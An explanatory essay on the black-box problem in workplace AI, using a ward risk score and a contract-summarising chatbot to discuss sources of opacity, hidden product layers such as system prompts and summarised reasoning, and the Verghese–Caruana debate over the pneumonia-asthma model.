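# The black-box problem at work: deciding how to use AI tools whose reasoning cannot be seen

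## What does it mean to call an AI tool at work a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Many artificial intelligence (AI) tools used at work give an answer without explaining how they reached it, and the person who receives the answer still has to decide what to do with it. For example, a nurse reads a risk score beside a patient's name, or a buyer reads a summary of a contract that nobody in the office has read in full. Neither can trace how the tool produced its output, though they will be accountable for what happens next.

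Such situations are now common. In August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 55% of people in work used AI for work or education in May and June 2026, while 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using any AI technology. The two British figures are not fully comparable, because the workers' figure includes use for education. But ONS suggests that part of the gap may come from people who pick up tools on their own. In those cases, the employer may well not have examined the tool before its answers are used at work.

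### Written rules and fitted numbers

Ordinary software follows rules that somebody wrote. Suppose a hospital wants a warning when a patient on a general ward is getting worse. A programmer could write a rule that shows an alert when the patient's temperature passes 38 degrees and their pulse passes 90 beats a minute. It may be a poor rule, since some very ill patients have a normal temperature, but anyone who reads it can say why an alert appeared, and a doctor who dislikes it can ask the programmer to raise the pulse threshold to 100.

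Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, produces the alert differently. Developers collect the records of past patients, including what happened to each one, and choose a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters are arbitrary at first, so the formula's predictions are worthless. A training program runs the formula on the old records, measures how far the predictions were from the real outcomes, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The model is the formula with its final parameters. If temperature affects the score, it does so because of the parameter values that training produced, since nobody wrote a rule about temperature.

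Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, describe the contrast as one between data and rules. They add that the function fitted to the data can be too complex for even its designer to follow. Their example is AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go against human champions. Its developers could not explain its moves.

They also point out that not every algorithm is a black box, and the same holds for fitted models. The simplest one for the ward would be

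score = b + w₁ × temperature + w₂ × pulse

which has three parameters: b, w₁ and w₂. Training picks their values, but a person can read them afterwards, because w₂ is just the amount by which the score rises for each extra heartbeat a minute. This is an interpretable model: a model simple enough for a person to follow its own calculation from input to output.

A neural network is a much larger formula that passes the measurements through layers of intermediate sums. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a separate parameter, adds up the products and a constant, puts the total through a simple curve and passes on the result. Even a toy network with twenty input measurements, two layers of a hundred units each and one output score has 12,301 parameters. Its owner could print them all, but the printout would not help much, because there is too much arithmetic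 for anyone to read as a reason. No single parameter need represent the effect of pulse, and the effect of a faster pulse on the score can depend on the other nineteen measurements.

### A score and a page of text

The ward score is a decision-support system, software that gives a person a prediction, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. It produces only a number, for example from 0 to 100, and the nurse decides whether to call the doctor about it.

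The contract summary comes from a large language model, a neural network trained on text. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Chatbots and AI agents both work this way, but in an agent the surrounding software also turns some of the model's output into actions, such as sending an email or changing a file. Office use of these tools is mostly routine. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) lists drafting, summarising and generating ideas among the tasks that US employees do more efficiently with AI. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, 60% of the workers who used AI said that they did "very little" of their job with it, and the most common task was summarising information. The buyer is therefore a typical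 user. She gives a chatbot a forty-page supply contract, asks for the terms on which her firm can end it, and then asks for a draft letter to the supplier.

Businesses already use both kinds of tool. The ONS reports that 18% of British businesses with ten or more employees used large language models in June 2026, and 12% used machine learning to process data, the category closest to scoring tools.

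The nurse and the buyer both face a black box, but the buyer can check its output sooner. She cannot see why the summary leaves out a penalty clause, but she can discover the omission by reading the contract herself. The nurse can take the patient's pulse again, but she has to wait a few hours to learn whether the score's prediction was right. The hospital can compare a year of scores with what happened to the patients and count how often a high score came before a real decline. This is harder for the buyer's firm, because a summary can go wrong in too many ways for one such count to cover. How far a person can see into a tool is therefore a separate matter from how easily that person can check its output.

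### Opaque to whom?

*Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Goisauf and Cano Abadía, 2022), a review of 56 papers, found several definitions of a black box. One is a system whose workings an outside observer cannot see. Another describes "oracular inference engines that render verdicts without any accompanying justification". A third is a system with no audit trail, a record of the steps that led to a recommendation. These are different problems, so solving one may not solve another. For example, a company could publish every parameter of its model and still give no justification for any verdict. A chatbot will give a justification whenever a user asks for one, but this does not make its workings any easier to follow.

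The definitions all involve a person who wants to follow something and cannot, and for a decision at work it matters a good deal who that person is. Opacity is a person's lack of access to, or understanding of, how a system reaches its outputs. Zhang and Zhang trace it to trade secrecy, users' lack of technical training and the complexity of the models themselves, which do not affect everyone who deals with a tool equally.

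Suppose the hospital in the earlier example bought its ward score from a software company. At three in the morning, the score is 72 for a patient the nurse had thought was stable. She can see the score, the patient and the chart, but she does not know which measurements go into the score, whether last night's blood test was in the system when the score was calculated, or whether 72 means that seven in ten patients with this score get worse or something else.

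The hospital's data team knows more because it connected the software to the patient records. It can list the measurements that go in and say how often the score updates. It may also have compared last year's scores with patient outcomes on that ward. It probably doesn't have the model's parameters or the records the company used to train the model, if the contract of sale keeps those private.

The company has all of that. Its engineers can run the patient's data again with a slower pulse and watch the score drop to 58, and they can test as many other cases as they like. But if the model is a large neural network, they cannot fully explain, in terms a doctor would recognise, why these measurements together produced a score of 72. Even a full mathematical account might not help on the ward. As Zhang and Zhang observe, these systems work with statistical correlation, not medical cause, so the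 computation is hard to translate into a medical explanation.

All three cases involve the same tool and the same 72. Calling the tool "a black box" without saying for whom leaves out information that somebody could act on. For instance, the nurse doesn't know which measurements go in, but the data team could list them on one sheet of paper.

That sheet of paper would be an example of transparency, which means the availability of information about a system's data, design, tested performance, limits and workings. Some official usage is broader. Guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on managing AI risks at work ties transparency to a worker's ability to make sense of how a system operates and what its actions mean. That is a reasonable goal, but information can be available without being understood. A supplier can provide a 200-page technical file that does not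 help the nurse understand the system. It is more useful to reserve "transparency" for the availability of information, and to ask separately whether the person who needs it can understand it.

An explanation is narrower. It is an account, which may be false, of why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. "The score rose mainly because the breathing rate went up" explains one output. "The score tends to run high in patients with chronic lung disease" explains general behaviour, and may well be more valuable to a nurse on a lung ward.

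### Accept, check, overrule or leave alone

The nurse has to act no matter how well she understands the score, and so does the buyer. A person with an AI tool at work has four choices.

- **Accept the output.** The nurse calls the doctor because of the 72; the buyer sends the letter as drafted.
- **Check it.** The nurse takes the pulse and breathing rate again or asks a colleague to look at the patient. The buyer reads the termination clauses for herself.
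- **Overrule it.** The nurse judges the patient stable and does not call, or calls about another patient whose score is low. The buyer throws the draft away and writes her own.
- **Not use the tool.** The buyer stops giving contracts to the chatbot, or never starts.

Workers accept, check or overrule one output at a time, but not using the tool is a decision about the tool as a whole, and they may not be free to make it. A hospital, for example, can require its nurses to record and respond to a score. Many office users do seem to be free to choose, since only 25% of British workers who use AI told YouGov that they do so because their employers make them. With an agent, the important decision can come before there is any output. If the buyer has allowed an agent to send letters without asking her, she can't check or overrule a letter once it has gone, so the decision that matters is the earlier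 one about what the agent may do on its own.

Checking every answer from an AI tool takes time, and saving time is often why the person uses the tool. Among euro-area workers who use AI and report no increase in output, the most common reason given is the time it takes to check and correct the results, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, which reports a European Central Bank survey. Suppose that a tool is right nine times in ten. A worker who accepts everything gets one wrong answer in ten, while a worker who checks everything may save no time. It would help to check only the wrong answer, but the worker needs some sign of which one it is. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting a tool's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. A survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) found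 that 74% of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, but this general concern doesn't help a worker identify which answers to doubt.

People can often check a human colleague's judgment by asking for the reasons behind it. If a doctor tells a nurse that the patient in bed four is in danger, she can ask why. His answer may settle the matter by showing that he noticed something she missed, or that he was thinking of the patient in bed five. His reasons may be incomplete or tidied up afterwards, but she can test them. The ward score comes with no reasons to test unless its makers have built in an explanation. A chatbot gives reasons when asked, but it generates them by the same piece-by-piece process as the original answer, and they may not describe what produced that answer.

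People can rely on a calculator without asking for its reasons because its rules are fixed and public, its task has one right answer, and it works equally well in every office. A fitted model has none of these advantages. It can do its arithmetic correctly and still be wrong because of what it learned to compute from its training data. Zhang and Zhang cite a health-care algorithm that used the cost of people's past care to measure how much care they needed. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. Nobody could have detected this from a single score. A model may also do worse on cases that differ from those in its training data, as Zhang and Zhang note, so a good record in one hospital does not show that it will work well in the next. According to the CDC guidance, the skills needed to verify an AI system independently before its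 use would be a heavy burden even for employers and safety specialists, so workers on the ward can hardly be expected to test it themselves.

A subtler difficulty is combining the tool's score with what the worker observes herself. The nurse may notice that the patient is breathing fast. If the score already includes the breathing rate, the 72 reflects most of what she noticed, and she would be counting it twice if it made her much more worried. If the score leaves breathing out, her observation is new evidence, and the patient is probably in more danger than she would judge from the score alone. The screen doesn't show her whether breathing was included, but a colleague could quickly tell her whether they had considered it.

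## Why can users not see how the tool reached its output?

Somebody could easily tell the nurse whether the ward score counts the breathing rate, but even the software company could not fully explain her patient's score of 72. In her article *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell drew this kind of distinction among three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy by companies or governments, users' lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of the models themselves. Zhang and Zhang list essentially the same causes, and different people can do something about each.

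### Secrecy and skill

Companies could publish the details they keep secret, but they have reasons not to. A competitor could copy a published model, and the records used to build a medical model contain private information about patients. The nurse, however, doesn't need the model's parameters or those records. She needs simpler facts, such as which measurements the score uses and how well it has performed, and a company can disclose those without giving its model away. The hospital has the best chance of getting them before it signs the contract, and some laws also require providers to disclose certain information.

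Ferretti and colleagues, cited by Goisauf and Cano Abadía, distinguish "procedural darkness", where the rules a system follows are not available, from "procedural ignorance", where the rules are available but people cannot understand them. Publishing the ward score's program code would end the procedural darkness, but the nurse would still be unable to understand the rules.

The hospital can remedy much of that ignorance without teaching nurses to program. If 72 is a position on a scale and not a 72% chance of decline, an hour's training could explain that. A member of the data team who reads code can answer questions for the whole ward. Zhang and Zhang think that better regulation and education can reduce both secrecy and lack of skill, but they regard the complexity of the algorithms as inherent to machine learning. Their claim about complexity is too broad, because some fitted models are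 simple enough to check by hand.

### Too many numbers to read

Suppose that a ward used this scorecard, with weights invented for the example:

score = 3 × (breaths a minute above 16) + 0.5 × (heartbeats a minute above 80) + 10 × (degrees above 37)

A patient with 22 breaths a minute, 96 heartbeats a minute and a temperature of 37.5°C scores 18 + 8 + 5 = 31. The nurse can do the sum on paper and see that breathing accounts for more than half of the score. If she finds that the pulse was really 86, she knows the score should have been 26.

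The toy network from the previous section has twenty inputs, two layers of a hundred units and one output. Each unit in the first layer has 20 multipliers and a constant, so that layer has 100 × 21 = 2,100 parameters. Each unit in the second layer has 100 multipliers and a constant, so that layer has 100 × 101 = 10,100. The output has 100 multipliers and a constant, which adds 101. The network has 12,301 parameters in total.

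The scorecard has one weight for the pulse. In the network, the pulse goes into all 100 units of the first layer, and each of those feeds all 100 units of the second, so the pulse reaches the score by 10,000 routes. The multiplier on any one route does not show how much the pulse matters. Suppose a unit adds the pulse to five times the breathing rate, subtracts 200, and passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. For a patient who takes 15 breaths a minute, a rise in pulse from 90 to 110 does not change the unit's output, because the total is negative both times. For a patient who takes 26 breaths a minute, the same rise increases the output from 20 to 40. The multiplier for the pulse is 1 in both cases. The effect on the score then depends on the other 199 units.

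Even the position of a number in the printout is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer, along with their parameters, the printout changes but every patient's score stays the same. Ten units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, all producing the same scores.

So publishing the parameters would not help the nurse. She could read the whole list in under three and a half hours, at one number a second, and still not know why the score was 72. At that rate, reading the parameters of a language model with ten billion of them would take her more than three hundred years. Publication could help an outside expert, though, who could then run the model on test patients without asking the company's permission.

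Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, uses the term inference opacity for this problem, in which experts who inspect the model cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. He considers five common properties of neural networks that might be responsible, and concludes that only size is. He starts with a model that people can read, such as a short list of if-then rules, and adds one property at a time. Nobody can understand a list of a million if-then rules, even if each rule is simple. Bends in the formula do not make it unreadable. Many people understand an income tax that takes nothing below a threshold and a fixed share above it, which is much the same shape as the unit in the example. Intermediate quantities are not the cause either, since people routinely combine several measurements into one.

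Søgaard concedes that he cannot prove that size is the only cause, but he found no example of a small model that experts could not follow. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) accept his account in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* and attribute the limit to human short-term memory, which cannot hold millions of weighted parameters. On this view, the network's owner has access to every step of the calculation, and the only obstacle is the number of steps. The remedy would be a smaller model or a smaller approximation of the large one, though an approximation has to leave something out.

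### How the records became the numbers

Søgaard separates inference opacity from training opacity, which means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the parameters. A simple statistic is easy to trace back to its data. If 120 of 1,000 past patients with a fever got worse, the rate is 12%, and anyone with the records can repeat the count in any order.

A network's training program works through the records in small batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch. Suppose the company has 100,000 records, uses batches of 100 and goes through the set 20 times. The program then adjusts all 12,301 parameters 20,000 times, or about 246 million small changes. Each change starts from the values left by the earlier ones. If the company shuffles the records and trains again, it will probably get different parameters. Hatherley and colleagues note that learning algorithms are highly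 sensitive to tiny changes in the training data, including its order.

According to Søgaard, training opacity comes from this step-by-step procedure, except where the procedure is certain to reach the same result in any order. A model can therefore have one kind of opacity without the other. People could easily follow a network with two parameters as it runs, but nobody could tell from the two parameter values which records produced them.

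A worker may run into training opacity when the training data turns out to contain errors. Suppose the company discovers that one hospital logged its blood tests under the wrong hour, and the nurse wants to know whether those records raised her patient's score. The company cannot find the answer by inspecting the model's parameters. It can remove the records, train a new model and compare the two scores, but part of any difference may come from other variation between the training runs.

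Another obstacle lies outside the model. Goisauf and Cano Abadía report that Ferretti and colleagues use "explanatory opacity" for a pattern that has no clinical explanation in current medical knowledge. An expert might establish that the ward score rises whenever a certain blood value drifts down overnight, and hospital records might show that such patients do get worse. If no doctor knows why, the nurse has a reliable sign but no explanation for it, and only medical research could provide one.

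### What a chatbot product adds

The ward score is a single model that turns measurements into a number, while the buyer's chatbot is a product that a company built around a model. The product has parts that the buyer does not see when she reads her contract summary.

The chatbot receives instructions before the buyer types anything. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's chatbot, Claude, starts every conversation in its web, desktop and phone apps with a system prompt, a text that goes to the model ahead of the user's own. The prompt supplies current information, for example about Anthropic's products, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it periodically. For current models, the company publishes one version, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used in other chats, including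 those with web search on. If the buyer suspects that an instruction to be brief made the chatbot leave out the penalty clause, she can look up the published prompt, but it may not be the one used in her chat. If her firm has built its own tool on the model, it may also have written further instructions.

The product may also draw on things she said weeks ago. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a memory feature that is on by default in the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans, so workers who start using the tool on their own are more likely to have it on than those whose employer provides it. If the buyer mentioned in the spring that she cares mostly about delivery dates, that could affect a summary written in the autumn. She can read, edit and delete what the product has stored, as long as she knows where to look.

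Many products fetch documents as well. The software runs a search, selects some of the results and adds them to the text from which the model computes its answer. The user may get links to the pages it found, but she gets no list of the ones it left out. In Anthropic's service for running agents, according to the company's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), an organisation can restrict the websites that a search may draw on, whoever sets up the agent can add a further restriction, and the agent receives only the results that pass both. Suppose the buyer asks such an agent whether her supplier is in financial trouble, and the only report is in a local newspaper that her firm's list excludes. The agent may answer that it found nothing, and she will not be able to tell whether there was no report or the search excluded it.

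A single answer can also involve several models. Routing sends each request to one of several models, for instance a cheap one for easy questions and a more capable one for hard ones. Anthropic's platform notes describe two related arrangements. The advisor tool lets the model doing the work consult another model. A feature added in October 2026 lets an agent write a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results, for jobs such as reviewing hundreds of documents. If the buyer used this feature on 300 contracts and it got one wrong, the mistake might have come from the agent that read the contract or from the program that merged the findings, and the final report would look the same either way.

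The amount of computation varies too. Reasoning models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, generate working text before they answer. OpenAI states that they produce less of this text for simple tasks and more for complex ones. The default settings also differ between models. Two colleagues who ask similar questions may therefore get answers that took very different amounts of computation.

### Updates and chance

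Providers change these products while people are using them. OpenAI's list of models for developers includes both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". The dated name identifies one version, but when a name has no date, the provider generally chooses the version. The list also gives a shutdown date of 10 August 2026 for "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", so any tool that relied on that model had to switch to something else by then.

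Providers do announce many of their changes, but to developers. Anthropic adds dated entries to its platform notes several times a month. The entry for 3 November 2026 records that text from three existing models now carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies it as AI-generated. The models kept their names, so a buyer would not have noticed the change. Some changes surprise developers as well. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that one type of reasoning summary had started to come back empty. A respondent reproduced the fault on three models and forwarded it to the company. A firm that tested a chatbot in the spring cannot assume that its staff are using the same product in the autumn, even if its name is the same.

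Two answers can differ even when the product has not changed, because the software usually picks each fragment of text partly at random. If it has a 70% chance of starting a sentence about the penalty clause at some point in the summary, about three runs in ten will skip the clause there, and the rest of the summary will continue from whatever was written instead. Developers have traditionally been able to reduce this randomness, but Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, can reject requests that include the usual settings for doing so, according to the platform notes.

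Chance also makes experiments harder to interpret. The ward score's engineers can lower the pulse, hold everything else fixed and attribute the whole drop in the score, from 72 to 58, to the pulse. But if the buyer deletes a paragraph from the contract and the summary changes, the cause may be the deletion or the software's random choice of words. She would have to run both versions many times to find out, which is more work than reading the contract.

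### Reasoning shown as a summary

In most products, the buyer cannot read the working text that reasoning models generate, often called the chain of thought, even though it looks like what she is missing. OpenAI says its interface for developers does not return this text, although the model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of fragments of it for one answer. Developers pay for those fragments and can see how many there were.

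Anthropic's *Thinking* says that users never see the raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary, and the newer Claude models omit even that unless the developer asks for it. Several of them may also refuse a request to set out their internal reasoning in the answer itself. Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent misuse. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs that Anthropic's coding tool had saved on his computer to inspect the model's reasoning. He found no text, only a 600-character signature that contained the reasoning in encrypted form, and Anthropic had the key.

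This is secrecy in Burrell's sense, and the companies could reverse it. The AWS guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass on the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run. It adds that the models on OpenAI's own servers will not offer this feature "for the time being".

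The buyer can ask the chatbot afterwards why it left out the penalty clause, but the reply may not draw on the reasoning it wrote while producing the original answer. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 dropped the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so they answered "why?" from the visible messages alone. GPT-5.6 models keep the earlier reasoning by default where it is available. A separate problem is that even a complete chain of thought may not match the computation that produced the answer.

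### What disclosure and training can remove

Providers and employers could remove most of the opacity that the product adds around the model by disclosing more. Providers could publish every version of their system prompts, attach a model name and version to each answer, and let users read the raw reasoning, though they would have to weigh the risk of misuse. The employer can tell its staff now what instructions it wrote for its own tools and which websites it has blocked. The list of measurements in the ward score could also be disclosed.

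Training helps when facts are available but workers do not know them or cannot interpret them. A nurse can learn what a 72 stands for. A buyer can learn where the memory settings are, and that a second run may produce a different summary. But training cannot show her an unpublished system prompt, and her employer should not expect her to guess its contents just because she has been trained.

Inference opacity and training opacity remain even for experts with full access to a large network. They can test the model, approximate it, or replace it with a smaller one that people can follow, if that one works well enough. Randomness is different because experts understand where it comes from. Nobody can predict which summary the buyer will get, but her firm can run the same contract through the tool fifty times and count how many summaries omit the penalty clause.

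## What did Verghese, Shah and Harrington argue about opaque clinical algorithms?

Verghese, Shah and Harrington (2018) argued in *What This Computer Needs Is a Physician* that doctors can work responsibly with a large neural network's predictions, even when the network's engineers cannot fully explain them, provided that the doctors do the explaining and make the decisions themselves.

Verghese, Shah and Harrington, who worked in Stanford University's Department of Medicine, made their argument in a two-page opinion article in the medical journal JAMA. This account relies on two summaries that quote the article's main passages, one by the trade publication Chief Healthcare Executive and the other Stanford Medicine 25's *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Patient Care*.

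### From keystrokes to algorithms

Verghese, Shah and Harrington begin with electronic medical records, which American medicine adopted quickly with the help of subsidies. Many physicians never saw the promised efficiency. Instead they got less time with patients and colleagues and more data entry, which the three call the "4000 keystrokes a day" problem. In the American Medical Association's *Dr. Abraham Verghese on how computers steal time with patients*, Verghese said it takes 16 clicks to give a patient one aspirin and 32 to give two. The three think this work has contributed to burnout, and they conclude that the records "serve their frontline users quite poorly". They want physicians to guide and monitor the introduction of AI to avoid repeating this.

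The records also matter because developers train medical algorithms on them. Verghese, Shah and Harrington warn about bias in this data, which an algorithm can reproduce and even exaggerate, as in the earlier example of past spending on Black patients. They also warn about missing context, where the record holds a fact but not the circumstances that gave it its meaning. They hope that software will take over much of the note-taking, and that physicians will use the time to observe their patients more closely and record more of what they see, which would give the algorithms better data.

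Chief Healthcare Executive reports that Verghese, Shah and Harrington reject the idea that a model is useless if it cannot explain causation or its own workings. That wording is the reporter's, so the safest reading is that they don't consider opacity alone a reason to discard a model. In their own words, they call for "separating prediction from action and recommendation", and for a partnership in which the machine predicts and "the human explains and decides on action".

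They set the condition that the machine should predict "at a demonstrably higher accuracy". The comparison isn't specified in the quoted passage, but they presumably mean higher than physicians manage alone. Physicians also have to add the social, clinical and personal context that the data lacks.

### The asthma rule

Verghese, Shah and Harrington illustrate missing context with a model that predicted better outcomes for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The example comes from a mid-1990s research project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues revisited in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is also safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

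Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used data on 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Some were neural networks, and one method produced if-then rules that anyone could read.

One of those rules, learned from one of the project's datasets, was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. They concluded that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals probably admitted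 most of them at once, some directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

This explanation is plausible, but it was the doctors' judgement, and Caruana's accounts give no figures for how quickly hospitals treated these patients. Later retellings are more definite. For example, *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) states that all the patients with asthma in the data received aggressive care.

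The neural networks were the most accurate models by the measure Caruana and colleagues report, but the team decided not to try them on patients. It assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and it knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining them without the asthma patients. But it worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially intensive care, a network might rate them as low-risk and doctors might send them home. The team went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. That model also gave asthma a negative weight, but someone could see the weight and change it.

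### How a readable model exposed the pattern

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of interpretable model, a generalized additive model, to the data on the 14,199 patients. It has the form

total = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each f is a curve that training fits to one measurement, and a person can look at it as a graph. The model had 46 of these, one for each measurement, plus ten terms for pairs of measurements such as age and cancer. A formula converts the total into a probability of death:

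risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose everything except asthma brings a patient's total to −1.5, which is a risk of 18%. If the asthma term is −0.5 (a value invented for this example), the total falls to −2.0 and the risk to 12%. A doctor who looks at the asthma graph can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, which is misleading when deciding whom to admit. She can have the term set to zero, which restores the 18%, or changed to, say, +0.5, which makes the risk 27%. The toy network from the previous section had no single term that she could correct this way.

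The model showed the same asthma pattern, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more intensive care explains these results too. The rule-learning program had produced no rules about these conditions, so nobody in the 1990s worried about them. A readable model fitted alongside a black box can give a useful warning, but it doesn't show everything the black box has learned.

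Some graphs reflected the record-keeping more than the patients' health. Risk was lower when nobody had measured blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney trouble, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero. Verghese and colleagues warned about this kind of missing context, which the researchers could notice only because they could read the model.

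Engineers could also have found the asthma pattern in a neural network by switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and watching the prediction fall, but they would have had to think of asthma first. With the additive model, a doctor can go through all 56 terms and pick out the ones that look odd.

In the pneumonia case, a readable model was about as accurate as the neural networks. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On this measure, the readable model, an additive model with paired terms, scored 0.857 and logistic regression scored 0.843. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data. So the case illustrates missing context well, but it is a weak argument for putting up with opacity, because the hospital could have had a readable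 model instead.

### Why a correct prediction can lead to the wrong action

The model was right that, among patients who had been admitted to hospital and given the usual treatment, those with asthma died less often. Caruana points out that an insurer could properly use this to estimate its future costs. But the doctors wanted to know whom they could send home, and Cooper and colleagues had data only on patients who had been in hospital.

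The table shows the difference with invented figures.

| Patient group | Risk of death if admitted | Risk of death if sent home | Deaths prevented by admitting 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 6% | 20% | 14 |
| Without asthma | 10% | 11% | 1 |

The training records contain only the first column of risks. A model fitted to them will correctly rate the asthma patients as safer. If a hospital then sends its lowest-risk patients home, it will start with the people who would benefit most from admission. To choose well, the hospital needs the last column, which compares what would happen to the same patients under two different actions. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* argues more generally that recommending an action requires a causal model, which links each possible action to the probabilities of its outcomes.

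An interpretable model cannot supply the missing data on treatment either. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the care each patient received to the data and retraining, which would probably make asthma appear as a danger. This could work if some patients with asthma had received ordinary care. If nearly all of them got rapid treatment, there would be almost no untreated patients with asthma to compare them with, and no hospital database can show how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues wanted such predictions carefully validated, preferably in randomised trials, before anyone relied on them. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to collect cleaner data.

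Knowing both columns of risks would still not settle the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making in Health Care*, Bundorf and Polyakova set out the standard economic view that a choice depends on the likely outcomes of each option and how much the person values them. Cooper and colleagues list some of what a mortality prediction leaves out: how ill the patient may become without dying, how long recovery will take, whether family at home can help, and what the patient wants. Verghese and colleagues are therefore right to separate prediction from action, and would be even if every model were perfectly transparent.

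*Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* distinguishes algorithms that inform a decision from those that suggest a particular action, but this distinction is easy to lose in practice. A ward score of 72 only informs the nurse. If the hospital adds a rule that nurses must call the doctor at 70 or above, the same score becomes a recommendation, and whoever chose the threshold has made part of the decision in advance.

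### Can a physician explain a result whose grounds are hidden?

Caruana drew nearly the opposite lesson from the pneumonia case, concluding that it can be dangerous to use a model one doesn't understand. In his slides for another talk in 2017, he insisted that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it. He wants experts to find the faults before the model reaches any patient, rather than relying on the physician treating the patient, as Verghese and colleagues do.

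The physician at the bedside will catch some of those faults. If a man with asthma is struggling to breathe and the screen shows a 3% risk of death, she will ignore the screen. But the patient in the earlier example had a predicted risk of 12% with the faulty asthma term and 27% after the correction. About 11% of all the patients in the data died, so nothing about a score of 12% would prompt her to ask whether asthma had lowered it. Caruana has the stronger argument on this point, because a physician's judgement may not protect the patient when a wrong score looks ordinary.

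The word "explains" is also a problem. If the physician cannot see why the model gave its result, it is unclear what she could tell the patient about it. She could make up a medical story that fits the number, but that story might have nothing to do with the calculation.

Verghese, Shah and Harrington could best reply that she should explain the patient's situation and her decision, not the model's calculation. She can tell the man that he is breathing fast, that asthma can make pneumonia more dangerous, and that he lives alone, so she wants him to stay the night. She can add that a computer put his risk at about average, but that its figures come from people who were already in hospital. All of this is true, and he can question any part of it. To say it, she needs to know which patients the model was trained on, but not how it calculates.

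She still has to do much of the same work with an interpretable model. Caruana and colleagues stress that their additive models capture correlations, and that human experts still have to infer the causes. The doctors in the 1990s did this when they explained the asthma rule. The readable model helped by giving them something specific to explain.

The reply is weakest when the score is the only reason to act. Suppose the patient looks well, his tests are normal and the ward score is 72. The physician can tell him that six in ten patients with such a score got worse within a day, if the hospital has counted, and that she would like a nurse to check on him every hour. That is an honest reason, although it doesn't tell him what may be wrong. It is probably enough for hourly checks, which do him little harm, but he could reasonably want more before agreeing to surgery. There is a wider dispute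 about how far a good track record can replace understanding. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a 2026 review, agrees that people must keep the final say in clinical treatment, but it also expects the machine to give reasons for its recommendations.

### What carries over to other jobs

The distinction between prediction and action applies wherever people have already been acting on the cases in the data. The buyer's firm might, for example, have a tool that predicts which suppliers will deliver late. One supplier gets a very low risk score, so she gives it less attention. Its deliveries had been on time because a colleague phoned every Monday to chase them, but the data didn't include those calls. When the calls stop, its deliveries start arriving late. She could have avoided this without understanding the model, by asking what people had been doing about the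 low-risk cases while the data was being collected.

The rest of the division of labour proposed by Verghese, Shah and Harrington depends more on how much the human knows. Caruana says that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule, but it took doctors to work out why the pattern existed and why it was dangerous. A new employee may not know enough to find a prediction odd, especially if the tool has replaced the work people used to learn from.

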